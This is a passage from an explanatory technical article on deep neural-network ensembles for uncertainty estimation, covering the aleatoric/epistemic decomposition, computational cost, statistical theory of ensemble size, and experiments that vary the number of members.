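# How many networks an ensemble needs for uncertainty estimates, and what they cost in real time

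## How an ensemble of networks estimates uncertainty, and what it costs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. An ensemble is several such networks for the same task, whose outputs are combined into one. Each network is a member, and the number of members is the ensemble size, M. Ensembles have long been used to make predictions more accurate. They also give an estimate of uncertainty, because a wide spread among the members' predictions for an input is a reason to trust the combined prediction less. Disagreement means any measure of that spread on one input.

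Each extra member makes the uncertainty estimate more stable but adds another network to train, store and run. Running time hardly matters to a researcher who analyses data overnight. But a robot controller, or a program that monitors a car's camera feed for problems, has to finish before a deadline, and using ten members instead of three may make the method too slow to use.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and no better model could tell which from that image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls this split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the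 model and its inputs. With a second camera as an added input, for instance, a model might be able to identify the smudged digit.

### Why one network's confidence can mislead

A network that classifies images outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. The largest is the network's confidence. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, and that calibration had worsened even as classification error fell. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021), write that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction.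 Temperature scaling can improve calibration with little computation. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before they are converted to probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the predicted classes.

One fitted number cannot help much with an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike the training data. The probabilities over the known classes must add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a digit classifier given a letter still labels it a digit. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) describes an industrial example in which a newly designed part arrives at a sorting station and the classifier assigns high probability to a wrong label without warning the operator.

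Many different functions fit the training examples about equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. A single network is one of these functions, and its output doesn't show what the others would have predicted. Training several networks reveals at least some of these differences.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs few changes to ordinary training. (The work appeared at a conference in 2017, and later papers mostly cite it by that year.) A deep ensemble in their sense is made as follows:

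1. Choose one architecture and draw M different sets of random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a random order of its own.
3. Use a proper scoring rule as the quantity to optimise.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their predicted probabilities with equal weights.

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, and only then. The usual choice is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for the true class scores 0.11, and a forecast of 0.01 scores 4.6. Minderer and colleagues point out that a proper rule guarantees calibration only at the minimum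 of the loss with infinite data, so a network trained with one can still be miscalibrated.

For regression, where the target is a number, the standard practice was to train a network to output one value. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had it output two, a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimised the NLL of a normal distribution:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

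The first term penalizes a variance larger than the error justifies, and the second penalizes a variance too small for the error.

Older ensemble methods often gave each member its own random resample of the data (bagging), which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling were enough. They also trained on slightly perturbed inputs (adversarial training) but marked this step as optional. On photographs of house numbers, its benefit faded as M grew.

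The habit of using five networks starts with this paper. Its training pseudocode lists M = 5 as the recommended default, without a derivation. The main regression comparisons used five networks, and a side comparison used five and ten. On ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper reports results for every ensemble size from one to ten. NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, while the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and then 18.7%. Five networks gave about 88% of the improvement that ten did, with half the computation. This is a good argument for using five to improve the average score on ImageNet, but the paper did not measure how steady the networks' disagreement on a single photograph is.

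### Why different starting weights give different functions

All the members have the same architecture and the same data, so it isn't obvious why they should differ usefully. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied this in *Deep Ensembles*, mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared pairs of networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by the fraction of images on which their predicted labels differed. The comparison of labels is the one that matters, because two quite different sets of weights can compute the same function.

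Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other and their predictions differed far more. Curved paths through weight space connected pairs of finished networks, and accuracy barely changed along these paths even though the predictions did. Training therefore has many good end points, and the starting weights largely determine which one a run reaches.

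The differences grow on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers and measured how far the members' probabilities lay from their average, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. Five independent runs scored 0.384. Five snapshots from one run scored 0.153, and five networks drawn from a simple normal distribution around one solution scored 0.034. Separating the two sources of randomness, they found that starting weights contributed more diversity than the order of the data. (On a graphics processor even identical starts and identical batches gave slightly different networks. On Google's TPU chips they gave the same function every time.)

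In these experiments, members trained in independent runs still made the same predictions more often than equally accurate networks with unrelated errors would. Some mistakes are therefore common to all the members, and disagreement cannot reveal those. In a harmless example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs. It adds that members that converge to similar solutions give a narrow spread even around a wrong answer.

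### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An ensemble whose members output full probability distributions estimates each kind of uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) describes the two decompositions now in common use, one based on variance and the other on entropy.

In regression, member m gives a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Writing μ̄ for the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

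$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first part is the mean of the members' variances and the second is the variance of their means.

In classification, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a list of probabilities is $H[p]=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. With p̄ for the members' average,

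$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The second part equals the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, which is the average amount one would learn about the outcome from knowing which member to use. The spread that Fort and colleagues measured on house numbers has the same form, up to a factor of M.

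In this example, five members estimate the distance to an obstacle, each with a variance of 1 m², and another five estimate the probability that an image contains a pedestrian. The numbers are invented, and the entropies are in bits.

| Input | Outputs of the five members | Combined | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, members agree | 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 m | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 m² |
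| Distance, members disagree | 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 m | 20 m | 1.00 | 18.00 | 19.00 m² |
| Pedestrian, members agree | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 bits |
| Pedestrian, members disagree | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.446 | 0.971 bits |

The combined distance is 20 m for both inputs, and the third member alone would have given 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m for both. The ensemble distinguishes them because its standard deviation is about 1 m for one and 4.4 m for the other. In the pedestrian case, even the total uncertainty is the same for both images. Only splitting it into its two parts distinguishes an image on which the five members are all uncertain from one on which their predictions disagree.

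Suppose the obstacle in the second row is really 26 m away. Leaving out the constant, the third member alone gets an NLL of 18, and the ensemble gets 2.4. If the obstacle is really 20 m away, the third member gets 0 and the ensemble gets 1.5, a worse score because the ensemble is more cautious.

People sometimes leave out aleatoric uncertainty, train ordinary single-output networks and use the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty estimate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this with five networks that predicted the release years of songs. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values contained 20%. On a dataset of Boston house prices, increasing the number of such networks from five to ten improved NLL from 17.3 to 10.6, but a single network that had learned its own variance reached 2.6, and five of those reached 2.4.

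Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that the two decompositions roughly match when each member's distribution is close to normal with near-constant variance, and diverge otherwise. For example, if one member predicts that a cyclist will swerve left or right with equal probability, and another predicts that the cyclist will go straight, their means coincide. The variance formula then gives zero epistemic uncertainty, but the mutual information is positive because the predicted distributions differ. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends the entropy version for this reason.

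*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects objections to mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is largest when members put all their probability on different classes. It is smaller when their predictions scatter evenly over every possibility, even though that looks more like complete ignorance. Tomov and colleagues reported in 2025 that existing estimators perform close to chance when the data contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty. It seems safest to treat the epistemic term as a score and test its usefulness on the task at hand.

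### How to score the estimates

NLL measures a forecast's accuracy and its stated uncertainty together, so a low value doesn't show which of them was good. Calibration measures the stated uncertainty separately. For classifiers, the common summary is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that it is sensitive to the grouping. For regression, the equivalent is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside, say, 95% intervals.

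AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so multiplying every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

Deep ensembles usually do well on these measures, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto gold standard. They add that the lead over other methods narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated, and that ensembles achieve much of this lead with M times the training computation, so comparisons should hold computation equal where possible.

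### Four costs that grow with M

An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs and storage for M sets of weights. On a small device, storage can be the tightest constraint. Each input requires M evaluations, which take M times the arithmetic and roughly M times the energy of one. They also take time. Latency is the time from receiving an input to delivering the output, and the deadline is the latest moment when that output is still useful. At Thuy and Benoit's sorting station, the conveyor belt sets the deadline because a correct label is useless once the part has gone past.

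Running the networks in parallel reduces only the elapsed time. Suppose a controller has 20 milliseconds per cycle and one network takes 6. Five networks run in sequence take 30 milliseconds and miss the deadline. On five separate processors they take about 6 milliseconds, plus a little time for averaging, but storage and total computation are still five times those of one network. If the networks share one chip, the time falls somewhere in between and has to be measured. Training can be run in parallel in the same way because each network trains independently.

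One method can need less training and storage than another but more evaluations per case. Tangsali and colleagues compared their ensemble with two other methods. They list five training runs, five stored models and five evaluations per case for the ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and evaluates it repeatedly with random parts switched off, needed one training run and one stored model but twenty evaluations per case. The other method replaced the network's output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that computes a variance directly. It needed one training run, one stored model and one evaluation per case, though the training was more complicated.

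### Three uses that may need different sizes

Some users want only a better average prediction. The ImageNet figures apply to this use, and the gain beyond five members was small. Others want to rank inputs by uncertainty. An engineer who can run a full simulation on only ten designs out of a hundred needs the worst ten near the top of the list, but the scale of the scores doesn't matter. A safety monitor raises an alarm when the disagreement on an input exceeds a fixed threshold, so both the scale and the error in each estimate matter.

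Tangsali and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks to predict pressure and friction over the surface of cars with a fastback rear. On unseen cars of that shape, the 95% intervals from the raw spread covered only 68% of the true values. The same ensemble's spread was still informative for ranking errors, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between spread and error at points on the surface. Multiplying the spreads by constants of about 2.6 to 3.4, fitted on 100 further cars, raised coverage to 95% without changing the ranking within each predicted quantity.

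The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar shapes was 0.88 for estate cars but 0.56, barely above chance, for notchbacks, whose shape is closer to the training set. The pressure error was 35% higher on estates than on fastbacks, while the spread was 11% higher. A threshold tuned on fastbacks would therefore have understated the increase in error. Multiplying the spread by a constant cannot correct this, because it scales the spread on both body types equally. All these results are for M = 5, so they do not show how a larger ensemble would have performed.

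The three uses probably respond differently to M. A benchmark score averages over thousands of inputs, which evens out much of the variation due to which members happened to be trained. A ranking holds as long as errors in the individual scores are small compared with the differences between inputs. An alarm depends on a single spread computed from M numbers, so for an input near the threshold, different starting weights can change whether it goes off.

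## What statistical theory says about small ensembles

A few members are enough to estimate the average prediction fairly well, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread, which an alarm depends on. If the members behave like random draws from some distribution of networks, the size of both errors can be calculated with elementary statistics.

### The error of the average

Suppose each member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The correlation is 1 if the two errors are always identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are M variances of s² and M(M−1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides the total by M²:

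$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left(Ms^2+M(M-1)\,rs^2\right)=rs^2+\frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{M}.$$

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI agents, derives the same formula and adds that r can stand for the average correlation when some pairs are more correlated than others.

The term rs² is the error the members have in common, and adding members does not reduce it. The rest shrinks in proportion to 1/M. An ensemble of M members therefore achieves a fraction 1 − 1/M of the possible reduction in error from a single member, whatever r is. That is 50% with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten, so five members should achieve 89% of the improvement that ten do. In the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the figure was 88%, although they measured NLL and the formula is for squared error.

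*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of members, M/(1+(M−1)r), the number of members with unrelated errors that would perform equally well. At r = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 with unrelated errors, ten to 1.8, and an unlimited number to only 2. At r = 0.2, the corresponding figures are 2.8, 3.6 and 5.

It may seem odd that separately trained networks have correlated errors at all. The answer depends on what one treats as random. For one input and one training set, only the starting weights and the order of the data vary, so the members are independent and r is zero. Whatever they all get wrong is then a fixed bias. Across many inputs this bias takes different values, and it appears as a positive correlation between the members' errors. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making ensemble members more diverse, quotes a decomposition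 by Ueda and Nakano (1996) that has room for both:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)\text{covariance}.$$

More members reduce only the contribution of the variance. The bias stays the same, and the covariance counts for slightly more as M grows.

### When another member helps

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that an ensemble of M members does at least as well on average as one of M − 1 if two conditions hold. The loss must be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Squared error and NLL are both convex. The members must also be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are exchangeable.

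Adding a member never increases an ensemble's expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable. The average of three predictions equals the average of the three possible two-member averages, and the same holds for any M when one member is left out at a time. By convexity, the full ensemble's loss is at most the mean loss of these smaller ensembles, which all have the same expected loss because their members are exchangeable. For squared error, the gain from adding the M-th member is exactly (1−r)s²/(M(M−1)). The fifth member removes 1/20 of the removable error (1−r)s², the tenth 1/90 and the twentieth 1/380.

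If the members are not exchangeable, adding one can increase the variance of the average. An example from the paper adds a copy of the first member to an ensemble of two independent members. The first member's prediction then has a weight of two thirds, and the variance of the average rises from 0.50s² to 0.56s².

Classification error is not convex, so adding members does not always reduce it. With enough members, and under some technical conditions, adding more reduces the error on inputs that an unlimited ensemble would classify correctly and increases it on inputs that it would get wrong. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of labelling an image correctly and the ensemble takes a majority vote. Three members are right 65% of the time and five are right 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the figures are 35% and 32%. Mattei and Garreau saw this pattern in a Monte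 Carlo dropout ensemble that distinguished melanomas from benign lesions. Accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend as the ensemble grew, while NLL fell steadily.

The guarantee holds on average over training runs, so adding a sixth network can still make a particular ensemble of five worse. It also doesn't cover scores such as AUROC and expected calibration error, which depend on many predictions together and are not convex losses on one averaged prediction. In regression, the guarantee holds for the average of the members' probability curves, but not necessarily for a single normal curve with the same mean and variance.

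### How far the average can stray on one input

A controller acts on a single averaged output, so it matters how far this lies from the output of an unlimited ensemble. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, derive a bound. Let τ be the standard deviation of one network's output on the input, taken over all random starts. The probability that the average of M members misses the unlimited average by more than a tolerance δ is at most

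$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\tau}{\delta\sqrt{M}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{M\delta^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

For τ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.38 with five members, 0.14 with ten and 0.03 with twenty. It is loose for small ensembles, since the exact probabilities for normally distributed outputs are 0.26, 0.11 and 0.025.

The derivation relies on normally distributed outputs, which Gerken and Kessel justify by assuming infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. In that limit τ also has an exact formula, but computing it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, which they call prohibitive in practice. An engineer would have to estimate τ from the ensemble members, and that estimate is poor when there are few of them.

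They also give a simpler rule for choosing M. In this example, it requires 20 members to keep the chance of exceeding the tolerance below 5%. The rule is valid only when M is at least 2τ²/δ², which is eight here, so it does not apply to an ensemble of five. To check the theory, they trained between 100 and 10,000 networks on a small physics problem whose infinite-width prediction can be computed. The averages came closer to that prediction as the networks became wider, and beyond 1,000 members the remaining fluctuations were too small to see.

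### Disagreement is much harder to estimate

The spread of M members on an input is an estimate of τ. Writing μₘ for member m's output and μ̄ for the average, the usual estimate of τ² is

$$V=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Another M networks, trained in the same way on the same data, would give a different V. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, a study from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, quote the standard formula for how much V varies. It depends on the fourth moment of the outputs, the average fourth power of their distance from the mean. For normal outputs this is 3τ⁴, and the relative standard error of V simplifies to

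$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% of the true variance. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. The error is larger when the outputs have heavier tails, because a rare extreme member changes the estimate a great deal. If the outputs follow a Laplace distribution, whose fourth moment is twice that of a normal distribution with the same variance, the error with five members is 105%.

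How this affects an alarm depends on where the threshold lies relative to the true spread. Suppose a monitor estimates the distance to an obstacle and raises an alarm when the standard deviation of the members' estimates exceeds 1 m. If the true spread is 3 m, the alarm should clearly go off, but it won't if the members happen to agree so closely that the measured spread is less than a third of the true one. If the true spread is 1.5 m, the alarm should still go off, but with less margin. The table gives the chance of a miss in each case for normally distributed outputs, together with the two measures above.

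| M | Share of removable error removed from the average | Relative standard error of V | Chance of a miss, true spread 3 m | Chance of a miss, true spread 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 141% | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 11% | 36% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 0.06% | 9% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% | below 0.001% | 2% |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | below 0.001% | 0.03% |

Five members are therefore enough to detect a spread far above the threshold, but they miss more than a fifth of cases when the true spread is 1.5 times the threshold. Larger ensembles also give fewer false alarms. If the true spread is 0.5 m, the measured spread exceeds 1 m in 4.6% of cases with two members, 1.8% with three and 0.3% with five.

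These chances apply to each new training of the whole ensemble, not to each new camera frame. The members are fixed after training, and successive frames of the same obstacle are nearly identical inputs. An ensemble whose members agree too closely on one frame will probably do so on the next, so checking twenty frames gives much less protection than twenty independent checks would.

### The M/(M−1) correction

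The variance formula for an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty usually divides by M, whereas V divides by M − 1. The members' average is calculated from the same M numbers as the spread, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does. On average, the squared distances from the true mean add up to Mτ², while those from the members' own average add up to only (M − 1)τ². Dividing by M therefore underestimates the variance, giving on average half the true value with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) removes this bias.

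In the earlier distance example, the correction raises the epistemic variance of the five disagreeing members from 18 to 22.5 m². *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) uses the corrected variance in its uncertainty score.

For a fixed M, the correction multiplies every variance by the same number, so it doesn't change how the ensemble ranks inputs by epistemic variance, and tuning a threshold on that ensemble accounts for the factor. The correction matters when someone tunes a threshold with ten members and then deploys three to save time. Without it, the average variance on the same inputs would fall by 26%. The correction doesn't reduce the noise in V, and the standard deviation obtained by taking the square root is still about 6% too low on average with five members and 20% too low with two.

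### Limits on the entropy measure for classifiers

For classifiers, mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, studied which values this measure can take when M is finite. They start with a proved upper limit, with C for the number of classes and natural logarithms:

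$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}\le\log\big(\min(C,M)\big).$$

The mutual information for an ensemble of M members and C classes cannot exceed log M or log C, whichever is smaller. With two classes, two members are enough to reach the limit. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 1.6 nats for five members, 2.3 for ten, and 6.9 for 1,000 or more. The limit on small ensembles takes effect only when members are confident and nearly all choose different classes, so it will rarely matter for ordinary inputs.

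A different restriction affects confident predictions, which are much more common. If every member is completely certain, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty depends only on how the votes divide. With five members and three classes, the votes can divide in only five ways: 5–0–0, 4–1–0, 3–2–0, 3–1–1 and 2–2–1. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0 if all the members agree and at least 0.50 otherwise. With ten members, the lowest value above zero is 0.33.

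Members that are nearly certain fill in some of these gaps but not all. For example, if an ensemble's averaged probability that an image contains no pedestrian is 2%, its total uncertainty is 0.098. In an unlimited ensemble, all of this could be epistemic, with 2% of the members certain that there is no pedestrian and the rest certain that there is one. Five members cannot divide that way. At most 0.033 of their uncertainty can be epistemic, which happens when four members are certain that there is a pedestrian and the fifth gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 10%. With ten members the maximum is 0.048, and with fifty it is the full 0.098. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends partly on M, even when the averaged prediction is the same.

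Christensen and colleagues conjecture that arrangements like this, in which every member is certain except one, which divides its probability between two classes, always mark the edge of what is attainable. They prove this for two classes and any M. For more classes, their simulations and experiments agree with the conjecture, but they have no proof. They do prove that aleatoric uncertainty along these arrangements never exceeds log(2)/M, which is 0.14 for five members and 0.07 for ten. If the conjecture is right, the unattainable combinations all lie below that level. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the two uncertainties as independent there.

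This offers a partial explanation of epistemic collapse, in which measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as networks grow, even where the training data are inadequate. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and when predictions are very confident, most of the uncertainty measured by a small ensemble must be aleatoric. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause of the collapse.

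#### A downward bias with no simple factor

A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average, for much the same reason that it underestimates variance. Mutual information measures how far the members are from their own average, which is closer to them than the average of an unlimited ensemble would be. Christensen and colleagues show that the expected shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. No fixed factor such as M/(M−1) corrects the shortfall, because this divergence doesn't behave like a squared distance.

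They use the jackknife instead, a general method for reducing bias. It recomputes the estimate M times, leaving out a different member each time, and combines the results:

$$\text{corrected}=M\times\text{full estimate}-(M-1)\times\text{mean of the leave-one-out estimates}.$$

If the bias is roughly proportional to 1/M, the two terms cancel it. The method needs no further network evaluations, and when applied to the variance it gives exactly the M/(M−1) correction. In the earlier pedestrian example, where three members gave 0.9 and two gave 0.15, the jackknife raises the epistemic uncertainty from 0.45 to 0.55 bits. But it also raises the total uncertainty to 1.07 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two classes. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction is approximate and may fail to remove the bias in small ensembles, particularly when predictions are close to certain.

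Another remedy is to compare the members with each other instead of with their average. Gillis and colleagues describe a measure, proposed by Schweighofer and colleagues in 2023, that averages the divergence over all ordered pairs of different members. If the members are trained independently, its expected value is the same for every M. Gillis and colleagues object that the number of pairs grows with the square of M, but five members make only 20 pairs, and comparing that many short lists takes little computation next to running five networks.

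#### Experiments with varying M

Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They treated the last three classes of each dataset as out-of-distribution. Adding members improved detection of these classes with either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty as the score. The epistemic share of total uncertainty also rose with the number of members. They take this as evidence that larger ensembles reduce epistemic collapse.

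The bias complicates that reading, because an uncorrected estimate rises with M even if nothing else changes. After the jackknife correction, average epistemic uncertainty stayed mostly flat as M grew, though it still rose while there were fewer members than classes. Much of the apparent growth was therefore a small-sample effect. The same objection does not apply to the improvement in detection, because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked.

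They also varied the size of the networks from 4 million to 41 million weights. Accuracy and detection improved with size, but the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unfamiliar classes better than epistemic uncertainty did, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that responds to unfamiliar inputs.

### Noise in the spread hides its relation to error

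A common test of an ensemble is to plot its squared error against its variance. If the variance is trustworthy, inputs with twice the variance should have twice the squared error on average, and the plot should have a slope of 1. Spaeth and Roberts show that a small ensemble fails this test even when nothing is wrong with it.

When someone selects the inputs with the largest measured spread, the selection includes inputs whose true spread is large and inputs whose members merely happened to scatter. Errors on the latter are ordinary, so the group's average error is lower than its measured spread suggests. The opposite happens among inputs with a small measured spread, and the line flattens at both ends. Spaeth and Roberts derive the slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble should show:

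$$\text{slope}=\frac{\text{variance of }\tau^2\text{ across inputs}}{\text{variance of }\tau^2\text{ across inputs}+\text{sampling variance of }V}.$$

They tested this on artificial forecasts, which they made reliable by drawing the true outcome from the same normal distribution as the members. They used 200,000 cases, so the limited number of cases added almost no noise. The slope became flatter as they reduced the ensemble from 250 members to 11, closely matching the formula. For their medium setting, in which τ² varies moderately between cases, the formula gives a slope of 0.89 with 250 members and 0.24 with 11. It gives 0.11 with five members, a size they did not test.

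The flattening is weaker when the true spread varies more between inputs, as it would in a mixture of familiar and very unfamiliar inputs. Even then, the slope for normally distributed outputs cannot exceed (M−1)/(M+1), which is 0.67 for five members and 0.82 for ten. So a slope of 0.5 from an ensemble of five is weak evidence of a fault. Spaeth and Roberts recommend comparing the measured slope with the expected slope rather than 1, and show how to estimate the expected slope from the members' outputs alone if there are at least four members.

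Sampling noise doesn't explain every mismatch between spread and error. In the car study by Tangsali and colleagues, the error rose faster than the spread from fastbacks to estates, whereas noise would make the error appear to rise more slowly than the spread. They also grouped the cars by body shape rather than by measured spread, so the selection effect did not arise. More members would have made the estimated rise in spread more precise, but the error would probably still have risen faster.

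### What the members are a sample of

These results describe how closely M networks approximate an unlimited number from the same training procedure. They do not show that an unlimited number would give the right uncertainty. The Bayesian ideal is to average over every model that is plausible given the data, weighted by its probability. Deep ensembles do not sample from that distribution, as Gillis and colleagues point out, but from whatever distribution random starts and training produce. If the procedure never reaches some plausible models, the ensemble lacks their predictions at any M, and even a very precise estimate of τ can be far too small.

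*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI climate models with five conventional models based on physical equations. The AI models had different architectures, so they differed much more than networks that vary only in their random seeds, but all had learned to reproduce the same record of past weather, ERA5. For monthly temperature over land, the variance between the AI models was 0.73 K², compared with 2.18 K² between the conventional ones. Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the shared training data explain the difference, since every AI model learned the same seasonal cycle.

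The AI ensemble varied too little compared with ERA5, while the conventional ensemble varied too much and had larger biases. When Landsberg and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature by 2 K, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled to 1.42 K², partly because some of them responded in physically unrealistic ways. Disagreement should increase under unfamiliar conditions, and it did, but no formula based on M could have predicted by how much, or whether the increase matched the growth in error.

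## Experiments that vary the number of members

To find out how many members an ensemble needs, researchers vary only the number of members, M, and keep the data, architecture and training method fixed. Results usually improve quickly as M increases, then level off. Published recommendations based on these experiments range from five members to just over ten, partly because researchers measure different things and partly because they differ on what counts as a small gain.

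### Distorted photographs

Much of the support for five members comes from a Google study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) examined whether uncertainty estimates remain reliable when the inputs differ from the training data. They compared ensembles of ten networks with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The tasks used handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

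Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles held up best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though variational inference did better on strongly distorted digits. Temperature scaling calibrated well on undistorted and slightly distorted images but not on heavily distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters. Under medium and strong distortion, these were no better than the original networks, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

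The paper then tests ensembles of up to 50 networks, each with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew, but five networks gave most of the benefit, and the paper suggests that about five may be enough. This fits the theory, which predicts that five members give 82% of the improvement that fifty give. The evidence is narrower than its later use implies, because it comes from one dataset of small photographs and the paper's main comparisons all used ten members.

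### Measuring other methods in independent networks

An NLL of 0.80 means little by itself, because typical values depend on the dataset and the architecture. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, proposed a more readable unit. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the number of independently trained networks that would perform as well. For a method that averages k predictions per input, it is

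$$\mathrm{DEE}(k)=\min\{\,M\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{deep ensemble}}(M)\ \ge\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\}.$$

The calibrated log-likelihood (CLL) is minus the NLL after temperature scaling, so higher is better. Fractional results such as 3.4 networks come from linear interpolation between the values for whole numbers of networks.

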